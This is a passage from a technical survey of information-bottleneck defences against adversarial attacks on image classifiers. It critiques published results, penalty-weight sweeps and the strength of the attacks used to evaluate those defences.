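| One fixed pattern makes the classifier swap the classes | 0 nats | 0% | 100% |
| A different pattern for each class, neither of which has any effect | 0.69 nats | 59% | 0% |

A fixed pattern has no entropy, so the penalty is zero even though every prediction is wrong. With class-specific patterns, a classifier that is always right makes predictions that match the pattern, and this match is included in the penalty as dependence on the attack. Lowering the penalty would require making the classifier less accurate.

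A version that conditions on the true label y does work. Suppose a fair coin A, independent of the input, decides whether an attack takes place. Pinsker's inequality then gives

added error ≤ √( 2 · I(A;ŷ|y) )

This limit is zero for the harmless patterns and above 100% for the class swap, so it is correct in both cases. It depends on whether the attack changes the predictions within each class, which I(δ;ŷ) does not measure.

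In practice, Darabi and colleagues estimate the information with two MINE networks, using contrasting objectives similar to NAMID's. They report that adding the penalty directly caused catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses accuracy it had gained earlier in training. They therefore added a curriculum, which introduces the adversarial terms gradually:

loss = clean loss + η · [ adversarial loss + λ · Î(δ;ŷ) ] + diversity term

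Another network, the curriculum advisor, sets η between 0 and 1 using summary statistics of the information estimates, such as their mean, variance and skewness. The diversity term is meant to stop training from concentrating on examples with low information. In the formula as printed, the advisor learns to minimise this same loss, usually most easily by setting η to zero, which switches off the adversarial terms. The implementation may prevent this in a way the formula omits.

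An ablation on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, adds the components one at a time. The table reports detection scores (mean average precision, out of 100) averaged over four attacks and three kinds of object.

| Training | PointPillars detector | TED detector |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.6 | 68.5 |
| Adversarial training | 54.4 | 69.9 |
| With information penalty | 57.2 | 72.3 |
| With penalty and curriculum | 62.8 | 75.3 |

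The penalty adds 2.8 and 2.4 points, and the curriculum adds 5.6 and 3.0. No run uses adversarial training and the curriculum without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution to the full method is unknown.

Darabi and colleagues used eleven attacks, but did not include AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. At least one of the eleven was not working as a worst-case attack, because their best network scored higher under an iterated gradient attack (94.07%) than on clean inputs (93.63%) on ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes. A worst-case attack would not raise accuracy, since the attacker could leave the inputs unchanged.

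### Conditioning on the label

Another way to narrow the penalty is to exempt information about the class. In the earlier coin example, a penalty on I(x;z) is the same for the shape-only and texture-only codes, but a penalty on I(x;z|y) is lower for the shape-only code, which contains no information beyond the class.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, builds an objective on this quantity. With the weight on the penalty, it is

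minimise −I(z;y) + β · I(x;z|y)

The ideal result is a code with all the information about the label and nothing else. Fischer calls this the minimum necessary information.

Penalising I(x;z|y) is equivalent to using the ordinary information bottleneck with a weight of β/(1+β) on I(x;z), because I(x;z|y) = I(x;z) − I(z;y). The conditional form keeps this weight below 1, so a code that holds only the label always scores better than a constant code. But a network may not be able to learn such a code. If the best code it can learn carries 3 bits of other information for every bit about the label, a constant code scores better once β exceeds ⅓.

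The larger practical change is in the variational bound. VIB compares every code with a single reference distribution, while the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) learns a reference b(z|y) for each class:

I(x;z|y) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ b(z|y) ) ]

In the earlier example of two groups of codes with means of 1 and −1, VIB's penalty was 0.82 nats. If each group is a class, CEB's penalty is zero, the true value of I(x;z|y), once the two references match the classes. The network can therefore move the classes further apart without increasing the penalty. However, Geiger and Fischer proved that CEB's bound is not tighter than VIB's in general.

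Conditioning on the label does not separate robust features from fragile ones. Suppose every training image of one class has a faint tint that the other class lacks. A small perturbation could remove the tint, but a code that keeps only the tint contains all the label information and nothing else, so it scores as well as a code that keeps only the shape. Fischer presents the link to adversarial robustness as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

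### CEB on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, use a simple version. The encoder outputs a vector f(x), training adds Gaussian noise with variance 1, and a linear classifier works from the result. Each class has a learned centre μ_y, and the loss is on average

cross-entropy on the noisy code + (β/2) · ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

An image whose code lies 2 units from its class centre adds 2 nats to the penalty before weighting. The method needs only the noise and one learned vector per class, with no second network. Fischer and Alemi remove the noise at test time so, as with VIB, the bound no longer limits the information in the code.

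Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with β between 0.007 and 2.7, without adversarial training. Those with β above 0.37 fell to chance accuracy, which they attribute to the networks having too little capacity. The others kept 93.9% to 95.1% clean accuracy, close to the 94.4% of a network without a bottleneck. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the network without a bottleneck was 8% accurate, while many of the CEB networks did better than an adversarially trained model with 87.3% clean accuracy.

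These results depend on the architecture. Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the same kind of attack. The attack's step size was also only one fifteenth of the budget, so twenty steps could move a colour value by at most 1.33 budgets in total, which left little room to correct early steps in the wrong direction. Fischer and Alemi report results for PGD but not for AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, so the advantage over adversarial training may come partly from a weak test.

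They trained 86 ResNets on ImageNet, 80 of them with CEB, and varied network size, data augmentation and β. They report that CEB improved resistance to image corruptions, to natural photographs that often fool ImageNet models, and to targeted PGD. A targeted attack succeeds only if it makes the model predict one chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error.

### A conditional bottleneck for spiking networks

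Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, apply the same idea to spiking networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses over several time steps. These networks can save energy on specialised chips. The method, SCIB, again uses a separate Gaussian reference for each class but also learns its variance. One training step works as follows:

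1. Run the network for four or eight time steps and combine the spikes into one code.
2. Compute a mean and a variance from the code, and draw a noisy code z from that distribution.
3. Classify z, and compute the KL divergence from the image's distribution to the reference for its true class.
4. Add β times this divergence to the cross-entropy, with β = 0.4 by default, and update the network and the references together.

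A spike is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. Training instead uses a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smooth curve that approximates the spike. Attacks on the network need one too.

The results in the table use four time steps and a seven-step PGD attack. FEEL-SNN is an earlier defence that filters the frequencies in the input.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
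|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 92.94% | 0.78% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, FEEL-SNN | 88.07% | 21.33% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10, SCIB | 89.69% | 47.58% | 26.65% |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 73.80% | 0.38% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100, FEEL-SNN | 63.08% | 9.08% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-100, SCIB | 64.73% | 12.62% | 6.29% |

Without adversarial training, 26.65% at 8/255 would be a large gain, but Zha and colleagues used only PGD and two simpler gradient attacks, not AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the surrogate used in training can make a spiking network look more robust than it is, and recommends trying several surrogates, which Zha and colleagues do not report doing.

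The attack results also can't show that conditioning on the label helps, because they include no ordinary bottleneck to compare against. The tests with random noise do include one. Averaged over 18 combinations of noise and dataset, an ordinary bottleneck raised accuracy by 0.74 points over the undefended network, and SCIB raised it by another 0.67 points.

SCIB still lowered clean accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. The conditional penalty exempts label information in theory, but it pulls all images of a class towards one Gaussian. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that differences within a class, such as pose or texture, can be useful. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) distils knowledge from two teacher networks to reduce the loss of accuracy.

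### InfoAT: more weight on uncertain images

In *InfoAT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that images with high mutual information between input and code are easier to attack and need smaller perturbations. Their method trains harder on those images. MINE estimates information over many examples, not for a single image, so they instead use the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, which they argue is a lower bound on the image's information.

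The argument confuses two entropies. In a deterministic classifier, the information between images and predicted labels equals the entropy of the labels over the whole dataset. That is one number for all images. The entropy of the output probabilities for a single image measures how uncertain the classifier is about that image, and greater uncertainty means that the prediction carries less information. With ten classes that are equally common among the predictions, the two quantities add up to 3.32 bits:

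| Output probabilities for one image | Entropy, used by InfoAT | Information in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for one class | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 50% for each of two classes | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| 10% for every class | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

The reported link between information and vulnerability seems likely to rest on this entropy too. If so, it means that uncertain images are easier to attack, which is plausible because they tend to lie near a decision boundary. This also agrees with Darabi and colleagues, who describe attacks as most effective where the information between input and output is low.

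InfoAT's loss is

cross-entropy on the attacked image + 2.5 · H(p) · ‖p′ − p‖² − 0.2 · H(p′)

Here p and p′ are the output probabilities for the clean and attacked image, and H is their entropy. The middle term penalises changes in the prediction, more heavily when the clean prediction is uncertain. The factor in front of the squared difference is 1.73 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.14 for a 99/1 prediction. The last term is meant to raise the information in the code of the attacked image, which is the opposite of what MIMIR's penalty does. In practice it rewards uncertain predictions under attack.

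During training, a ten-step PGD attack maximises the cross-entropy plus the middle term. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested the defence against AutoAttack and InfoPGD, an adaptive attack that maximises the same two terms. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | InfoPGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.56% | 51.47% | 52.29% | 47.25% |
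| TRADES | 82.21% | 53.92% | 54.49% | 49.59% |
| MART | 79.24% | 56.01% | 56.63% | 48.45% |
| MART with entropy weights | 79.52% | 56.69% | 56.17% | 48.50% |
| InfoAT | 83.23% | 57.95% | 57.08% | 49.67% |

InfoAT's accuracy is 4.03 points higher than that of TRADES under PGD but only 0.08 points higher under AutoAttack, a difference of eight of the 10,000 test images. Across five combinations of dataset and network, InfoAT beat the next best method under AutoAttack by 0.08 to 0.55 points. The adaptive attack was much weaker than AutoAttack, so it hardly changes the assessment. InfoAT's clean accuracy is a point higher than that of TRADES, so it may offer a slightly better trade-off even where robust accuracy is the same.

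The row for MART with entropy weights shows the effect of the weighting criterion alone, because it replaces only MART's rule for weighting images. Over the same five combinations, the change in accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from −0.17 to +0.90 points and averaged +0.19. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting whole batches by a MINE estimate, which gives every image in a batch the same weight and so cannot pick out individual hard examples. The best of these runs reached 57.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 0.19 points below InfoAT.

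## How the penalty weight changes clean and robust accuracy

Each of these methods multiplies its information term by a tunable weight. In most published sweeps of this weight, either clean and robust accuracy rise and fall together, or robust accuracy changes a lot while clean accuracy hardly moves. With many other defences, a larger weight raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. *D2R* (2025), for example, adds two regularisers to adversarial training, neither related to mutual information. Raising one of their weights from 0 to 30 cut a WideResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.35% to 85.87% and increased its accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.80% to 53.87%.

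### MIMIR's sweep

Xu and colleagues tested three penalty weights for each of MIMIR's two estimators, using ViT-T on CIFAR-10 with 50 epochs of fine-tuning. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Estimator | Weight λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 74.69% | 46.28% | 62.0% |
| HSIC | 0.000001 | 74.90% | 46.19% | 61.7% |
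| HSIC | 0.00001 | 76.30% | 47.60% | 62.4% |
| HSIC | 0.001 | 69.63% | 43.17% | 62.0% |
| I_α | 0.000001 | 74.60% | 45.66% | 61.2% |
| I_α | 0.00001 | 75.53% | 46.75% | 61.9% |
| I_α | 0.001 | 75.00% | 46.11% | 61.5% |

Only λ = 0.00001 improved robust accuracy, by 1.32 points with HSIC and 0.47 with I_α. The other four settings did worse than no penalty, some only slightly. The largest HSIC weight lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points and robust accuracy by 3.11.

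The ratio in the last column barely changes, so varying λ did not trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. This is probably because the penalty applies only during pre-training. Adversarial fine-tuning then sets the class boundaries without the penalty, so λ mainly affects the quality of the features that fine-tuning starts from.

I_α seems less sensitive to its weight than HSIC. Raising the weight from 0.00001 to 0.001 lowered clean accuracy by 0.53 points with I_α and by 6.67 points with HSIC. But at the same weight, normalised HSIC can add up to 57 times as much to the loss (its maximum is 511, against 9 for I_α), so I_α might reduce accuracy just as much at a larger weight. If Xu and colleagues had used plain HSIC, which can't exceed 0.25, I_α would probably have reduced accuracy more than HSIC at λ = 0.001. The sweep therefore adds to the evidence that they used the normalised version.

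The best weight could also lie between 0.00001 and 0.001, a hundredfold range in which they tested nothing.

Each setting was run once. The sweep suggests that ViT-T varies more between runs than ViT-S, which had a standard deviation of 0.04 points under PGD. If ViT-T varied that little, the HSIC gain would be far too large to be chance. At λ = 0.000001, I_α can add at most 0.000009 to the loss, yet robust accuracy was 0.62 points lower than without a penalty. Unless the gradient of I_α is unusually steep, such a small term should make almost no difference, so most of this drop may be random. The drop is nearly half the size of the HSIC gain and larger than the I_α gain.

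Xu and colleagues then used HSIC with λ = 0.00001 in all their other experiments. These included ImageNet, where the batch size was 2,048 and normalised HSIC can be four times as large. The penalty might work better or worse there with a weight chosen for ImageNet.

### The learning rate had a larger effect

All the networks in the sweep had the low fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0005. Xu and colleagues kept the penalty at its chosen weight and tried higher rates:

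| Fine-tuning learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 76.30% | 47.60% |
| 0.001 | 80.69% | 49.56% |
| 0.01 | 85.62% | 48.78% |
| 0.05 | 85.12% | 50.30% |
| 0.1 | 84.51% | 50.40% |

The best rates added 9.32 points of clean accuracy and 2.80 points of robust accuracy, while the penalty added 1.61 and 1.32. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the sweep of λ at a higher rate, so their chosen weight is the best of three for a poorly fine-tuned network and may not be best for a well-tuned one.

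### HBaR's weights with adversarial training

In HBaR, λ_x weights the penalty on dependence between the layers and the input, and λ_y weights the reward for dependence between the layers and the label. Wang and colleagues varied both weights for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

| λ_x | λ_y | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.66% | 55.67% | 52.71% |
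| 0 | 0.0005 | 84.74% | 55.00% | 51.50% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 80.19% | 49.49% | 45.33% |
| 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 85.37% | 56.43% | 53.40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 85.61% | 56.51% | 53.53% |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 84.42% | 55.95% | 52.66% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 85.70% | 55.74% | 52.78% |

Using either term alone made the network less robust. It also lowered clean accuracy, by 5.47 points for the input penalty and 0.92 points for the label reward. The best pair of weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.82 points. Halving its λ_x reduced this gain by only 0.13 points, but multiplying both weights by ten reduced it to just 0.07. Clean accuracy was highest at the heaviest input penalty, so choosing weights by clean accuracy would not have found the best pair.

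The choice of weights mattered less on MNIST with PGD training. All nine pairs of weights that included both terms gave between 90.56% and 91.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, even though λ_x varied from 0.0004 to 0.003. Accuracy without HBaR was 86.62%.

Wang and colleagues recommend these ratios of λ_x to λ_y:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with or without adversarial training: between 1:5 and 1:10.
- MNIST with adversarial training: about 5:1.
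- MNIST without adversarial training: 1:50, with λ_x = 1 and λ_y = 50.

They don't follow the second recommendation consistently. For TRADES and MART on MNIST, they list λ_x = 0.001 and λ_y = 0.005, a ratio of 1:5. One of the two may be a misprint, so it is safer to tune the ratio when reusing HBaR on a new dataset.

### HBaR's weights without adversarial training

The weight affects the results much more when training doesn't include attacked images. Wang and colleagues fixed λ_y at 0.05 and varied λ_x for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack was 20-step PGD, and the HSIC values are for the last hidden layer.

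| λ_x | HSIC with input | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.45 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| 0.001 | 43.48 | 95.36% | 2.91% |
| 0.002 | 43.15 | 95.55% | 2.29% |
| 0.003 | 41.95 | 95.51% | 3.98% |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13% | 8.43% |
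| 0.009 | 3.96 | 94.70% | 10.83% |
| 0.01 | 4.09 | 92.33% | 2.90% |

Robust accuracy peaked at λ_x = 0.006. Moving the weight by 0.001 lowered it by 11 points in one direction and 19 in the other, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.3 points between 0.005 and 0.007. Input HSIC kept falling past the peak, but accuracy under PGD was 26 points lower at 0.008 than at 0.006, which would not be expected if less dependence on the input made the network robust. Such a narrow peak could come from one lucky run or from a weight at which PGD happens to work badly. Repeated runs and a stronger attack would test these explanations.

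The MNIST sweep is even stronger evidence against the idea that reducing dependence is enough. An input penalty of 0.01 with no label reward cut measured dependence (HSIC) by 93%, from 45.29 to 3.22, and left clean accuracy at 99.13%. But robust accuracy under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3 stayed at 0.00%.

Wang and colleagues increased both weights 200-fold, from 0.01 and 0.5 to 2 and 100, keeping their ratio at 1:50. Robust accuracy stayed between 5.00% and 8.33%, which is worse than guessing. The optimiser probably explains why it changed so little. At λ_y = 50, the label reward for the last hidden layer alone is about 444, while the cross-entropy of a network that is 99% accurate is usually far below 1. Doubling both weights therefore almost doubles the loss. These runs used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the loss by a constant has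 almost no effect.

### Why weights differ by orders of magnitude

The chosen weights on the input penalty range from 0.00001 to 1, even though all of them multiply some version of HSIC.

| Method and training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, pre-training | 0.00001 | – |
| HBaR with TRADES or MART | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| HBaR with PGD training | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| HBaR without adversarial training | 0.006 | 1 |

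For comparison, *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives 6 as the recommended weight for the TRADES penalty on CIFAR-10. That is 60,000 times the weight on the HBaR term when it is added to TRADES, but the two weights multiply quantities on different scales. The TRADES penalty is a divergence between two predictions for the same image, whereas the normalised HSIC used in HBaR can exceed 100 for a single layer.

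The batch size can also change the balance between HBaR's two terms. The limit on normalised HSIC with the input grows with the batch size, while the limit on normalised HSIC with the label stays at 9 for ten classes. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 100 lowers the input limit by 22%. HBaR's peak on CIFAR-10 is narrow enough for a change of that size to miss it. This might be one reason why IB-RAR, which used batches of 100, found so little robustness with a similar loss on ResNet-18.

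The appropriate λ also depends on network depth, because HBaR sums its penalty over all layers, and on the scale of the task loss. Cross-entropy for ten classes starts near 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. In an autoencoder, the error depends on how the pixels are scaled. A network that always predicts the average image has a squared error of 1 if the pixel values have a variance of 1, but only 0.06 if they lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. That difference alone changes the appropriate λ by a factor of 16. Even with λ fixed, the penalty becomes relatively stronger during training, because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as a classifier learns to fit its training images.

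HBaR's weights are 12 to 60 times smaller with adversarial training than without it on CIFAR-10, and 333 to 1,000 times smaller on MNIST. They are smaller even though the network still misclassifies many attacked images during adversarial training, which keeps the task loss high and might seem to call for a larger λ. A plausible explanation is that the HSIC terms are the only source of robustness when there are no attacked images, so they need large weights to have any effect. When attacked images already provide most of the robustness, a heavy penalty would mainly interfere with learning from them. The optimiser may also contribute, since the runs with TRADES and MART used stochastic gradient descent, where a larger loss produces larger updates.

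### A procedure for choosing the weight

Because λ means something different in each setup, it helps to measure the strength of the penalty by its effect on the weight updates:

r = λ · ‖∇Î‖ / ‖∇L‖

Here ∇Î and ∇L are the gradients of the information estimate and the task loss with respect to the encoder's weights. If their lengths on an average batch are 40 and 2, then r is 20 at λ = 1 and 0.01 at λ = 0.0005. Measuring the two lengths once gives r for every λ at that point in training.

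A sweep can then go as follows:

1. Set λ to zero and tune the learning rate, the schedule and any adversarial training loss.
2. Measure both gradients on several batches after the first epoch. Train with λ = 0 and with the weights that give r = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.
3. Log r, the penalty, clean accuracy and the average distance between codes throughout training, and stop runs that collapse.
4. Compare the remaining runs on held-out images under a strong attack, and try finer steps around the best one.
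5. Train the chosen setting and the λ = 0 baseline again with several new random seeds, and report only these new runs on the test set.

The ratio r spaces out the sweep, and no value is right in general. Wang and colleagues tried choosing HBaR's weights so that the cross-entropy and each HSIC term had similar values after the first epoch. Those networks had good clean accuracy, but only much larger weights gave relatively high robust accuracy. For a method with two terms, it makes sense to sweep the overall scale first with their ratio fixed, then vary the ratio, since either term alone can do harm.

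Complete collapse is easy to recognise because accuracy falls to chance and the penalty falls to zero, but collapse can also be partial. In the IB-RAR ablation, Xu and colleagues found that the input penalty alone reduced a ResNet-18 to 10.00% clean accuracy but left a VGG16 at 41.69%. Measuring the distance between codes helps detect a different problem, in which the network lowers a kernel penalty by shrinking its codes without removing information from them.

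For step 4, relying on PGD alone is risky because it may select a weight that makes the attack fail without making the network robust. The held-out set also has to be large enough. If two networks disagree on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 images and 0.3 points with 10,000. Wang and colleagues used a validation set to choose HBaR's weights, but Xu and colleagues don't mention one for MIMIR's sweep.

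New seeds are necessary because picking the best of several runs favours lucky ones. If six settings are equally good and runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the six will on average look 0.6 points better than it is. With ten settings, the average overestimate is almost 0.8 points, close to HBaR's best gain over TRADES in the CIFAR-10 sweep.

### Distilling from two teachers

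Sweeping the penalty weight can only find the best balance between clean and robust accuracy that a method offers. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) try to improve that balance. They start from information bottleneck distillation (IBD), which Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher network. IBD uses an adversarially trained teacher, and the student also learns to match the teacher's intermediate features on attacked images.

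Takahashi and colleagues add a second teacher, trained only on clean images. In their joint distillation method, the student minimises

loss = (1−α) · CE_clean + α · CE_robust + β · [ (1−α) · D_clean + α · D_robust ]

CE_clean is the cross-entropy between the student's and the clean teacher's predictions on clean images, and D_clean is the squared distance between their features. CE_robust and D_robust are the same quantities for the robust teacher on attacked images. Learned attention weights determine which student layers are compared with which teacher layers. The defaults are α = 0.9 and β = 0.8. A simpler version, double distillation, uses the clean teacher's predictions but not its features.

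Neither method estimates mutual information, and β does not limit it. VIB's upper bound works because it compares every image's code with the same reference distribution. Here the reference is the teacher's features for that image, so a student that copies them exactly has a feature loss of zero, however much information about the image those features contain. The feature term therefore compresses the student's code only as far as the teacher's features are already compressed. Takahashi and colleagues varied α but did not report a sweep of β.

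Their CIFAR-10 student was a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, and both teachers had 46 million. They measure the balance between clean and robust accuracy by the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a+b), which is low if either is low. RSLAD is an earlier method that distils only the robust teacher's predictions. The harmonic means below are recalculated from the two accuracies, because the published value for RSLAD doesn't match its accuracies.

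| Method, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.51% | 49.75% | 62.35 |
| HBaR | 85.07% | 49.75% | 62.78 |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 63.67 |
| IBD, α = 0.9 | 83.62% | 51.78% | 63.96 |
| IBD, α = 0.85 | 83.65% | 52.07% | 64.19 |
| Double distillation, α = 0.9 | 84.08% | 51.69% | 64.02 |
| Joint distillation, α = 0.9 | 84.02% | 51.89% | 64.16 |

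Most of the improvement over TRADES comes from having a robust teacher at all, since RSLAD is within 0.3 points of IBD under AutoAttack. With joint distillation at α = 0.9, the second teacher adds 0.40 points of clean accuracy and 0.11 points of robust accuracy. In Takahashi and colleagues' sweep of α, IBD with α = 0.85 has a higher harmonic mean than either two-teacher method at any α tested. This contradicts their conclusion that their methods consistently score higher than IBD. The differences are tiny, and Takahashi and colleagues report no repeated runs.

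The comparison above uses each method's better training setup, and the two setups differ in weight decay and number of PGD steps. When both methods used ten-step PGD and the same weight decay, joint distillation gained 0.77 points of clean accuracy and 0.08 under AutoAttack. In the other shared setup, it gained 0.76 points of clean accuracy but lost 0.39 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 58.28% to 59.45% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.04% to 28.79%. The second teacher thus raised clean accuracy in all three comparisons and slightly reduced robustness in two.

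Takahashi and colleagues also tried adjusting the balance between the teachers automatically during training. With joint distillation, clean accuracy rose to 86.77%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 47.14%, so they kept α fixed.

A larger student helped robustness more than a second teacher did. Increasing the student from 11 to 21 million weights raised IBD's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.74 points, to 53.52%. With a student of only one million weights, joint distillation was 0.74 points less robust than IBD, perhaps because such a small network can't learn well from two different teachers. IBD takes 260 minutes to train on one H100 GPU, and training with two teachers takes about 1.5 times as long.

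## Whether the robustness survives stronger attacks

Robust accuracy can rise because a network is harder to fool or because the attack works badly on it. Researchers have examined which explanation holds most closely for the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which adds noise to the latent code and penalises the information the code carries about the input.

### The original claim

Alemi and colleagues attacked their ImageNet model with the Carlini-Wagner method. They took 30 images that the VIB network classified correctly and tried to make the network label each one a soccer ball. The attack always succeeded against two networks without a bottleneck. Against VIB with β = 0.01 it succeeded 17 times, so they reported that the model resisted about 43.3% of the attacks.

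All 30 attacks made the model misclassify the image, although 13 did not produce the class the attacker intended. Alemi and colleagues acknowledge this and call it partial robustness. By the usual measure, accuracy on attacked images, the model scored zero. With only 30 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the share that missed the intended class is also wide, from about 27% to 61%.

In the 13 misses, the optimiser probably failed to find a solution within its limits. The attack had no fixed perturbation budget, so even a photograph of a soccer ball would have been a valid solution, provided the network recognised it. The perturbations were on average three times as large for VIB as for the original ImageNet network, but this may also reflect a poor search, which finds larger changes than necessary.

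The MNIST results raise a different problem, which is that the penalty can't explain some of the robustness. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, networks without a noisy layer had 0% accuracy, while VIB networks stayed surprisingly accurate even as β approached zero. At β = 10⁻¹¹, the penalty has practically no effect. Alemi and colleagues suggest that the noisy layer and classifier together behave like a quadratic function, which can be more robust than a linear one.

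### The 2021 re-test

Korshunova and colleagues, who included one of VIB's original authors, repeated the MNIST experiment with ten networks for each value of β. Under the fast gradient sign method, VIB again did much better than a network without a bottleneck. Its accuracy peaked at β = 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the original experiments.

At a budget of 0.5, on pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Some VIB networks scored well above that, which shows that the attack was failing because their gradients did not lead it to the most damaging perturbations.

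Korshunova and colleagues then attacked the networks with β = 0.01 using 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.2. They restarted the attack from different random points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. With enough restarts, accuracy fell to zero. At a budget of 0.1, VIB could be less robust than the undefended network when the attack used restarts.

The CIFAR-10 tests covered both VIB and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which weights its penalty by e^−ρ, so a smaller ρ means more compression. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, some undefended networks beat an adversarially trained network with a reported robust accuracy of 45.8%. Any CEB network that also beats it could be benefiting from the same flaw. Restarts again lowered CEB's accuracy substantially.

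The strongest test on CIFAR-10 ran three attacks in sequence:

- AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and five restarts.
- AutoPGD on a loss based on differences between the raw class scores, also with 100 steps and five restarts.
- MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong classes one by one, with 200 steps and ten restarts.

The undefended networks' accuracy fell to 0%. CEB's accuracy varied widely between random seeds, and the best network, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8%. Clean accuracy was above 90%, except in runs that collapsed during training. Korshunova and colleagues conclude that gradient obfuscation is the main reason these models look robust. But some CEB networks were clearly better than undefended ones under the strongest attack, so they call their results inconclusive on whether a bottleneck gives any real gain.

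Even 15.8% may be too high, because all three attacks use gradients and the sequence didn't include Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free attack. Korshunova and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect attack may explain some of the variation between seeds.

They also built a toy problem in which misleading gradients play no part. One feature ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the class. Another ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign gives the class 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only 1 bit, the sign of the reliable feature. In practice, the VIB classifier also used the weaker feature, so an attacker could fool it by shifting that feature by 1.

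In the same year, Qian and colleagues similarly judged VIB too weak against PGD, so they added adversarial training.

### How noise misleads gradients

A VIB network draws a new code each time it processes an image, so the gradient also changes each time. PGD uses only the gradient's sign for each colour value. If this random variation is much larger than the average gradient, the sign is wrong almost half the time.

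Suppose the random part is Gaussian, with a standard deviation ten times the average gradient for a given colour value. Averaging the gradient over several draws before taking the sign makes the direction more reliable:

| Draws averaged per step | Chance that the sign is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 12 | 64% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

With one draw of the noise, the colour value moves in the right direction on average, but only 8% as fast as it would with exact gradients. Alemi and colleagues averaged predictions over 12 draws to give the attacker a more consistent gradient, but 12 may be too few if the noise is strong. Running the attack with the noise switched off is another useful test, as long as the attacker then checks the result on the noisy network.

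Noise can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a network misclassifies a clean image in 5% of noise draws, 50 attempts on that image will produce at least one error 92% of the time. The final attacked images therefore need to be re-evaluated with fresh noise.

### How a saturated loss misleads gradients

The undefended networks had no noise, so noise can't explain their high PGD scores. A more likely cause is a saturated loss, where the network is so confident that cross-entropy is almost flat around the image. Korshunova and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 1,000 epochs, which gave them plenty of time to become that confident.

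If the correct class leads by a margin m in the raw scores, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to those scores shrinks roughly as e^−m. In exact arithmetic this would not affect PGD, which needs only the gradient's sign. In single precision, however, the part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's score rounds to zero once m exceeds about 17, and the part that raises the wrong classes' scores does so at about 100.

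An attacker can avoid the saturation of cross-entropy by instead maximising a wrong class's raw score minus the correct class's. The gradient of this loss is +1 with respect to the wrong class's score and −1 with respect to the correct class's, whatever the margin. If accuracy drops sharply when the attacker switches from cross-entropy to this loss, saturation was causing the cross-entropy attack to miss adversarial inputs.

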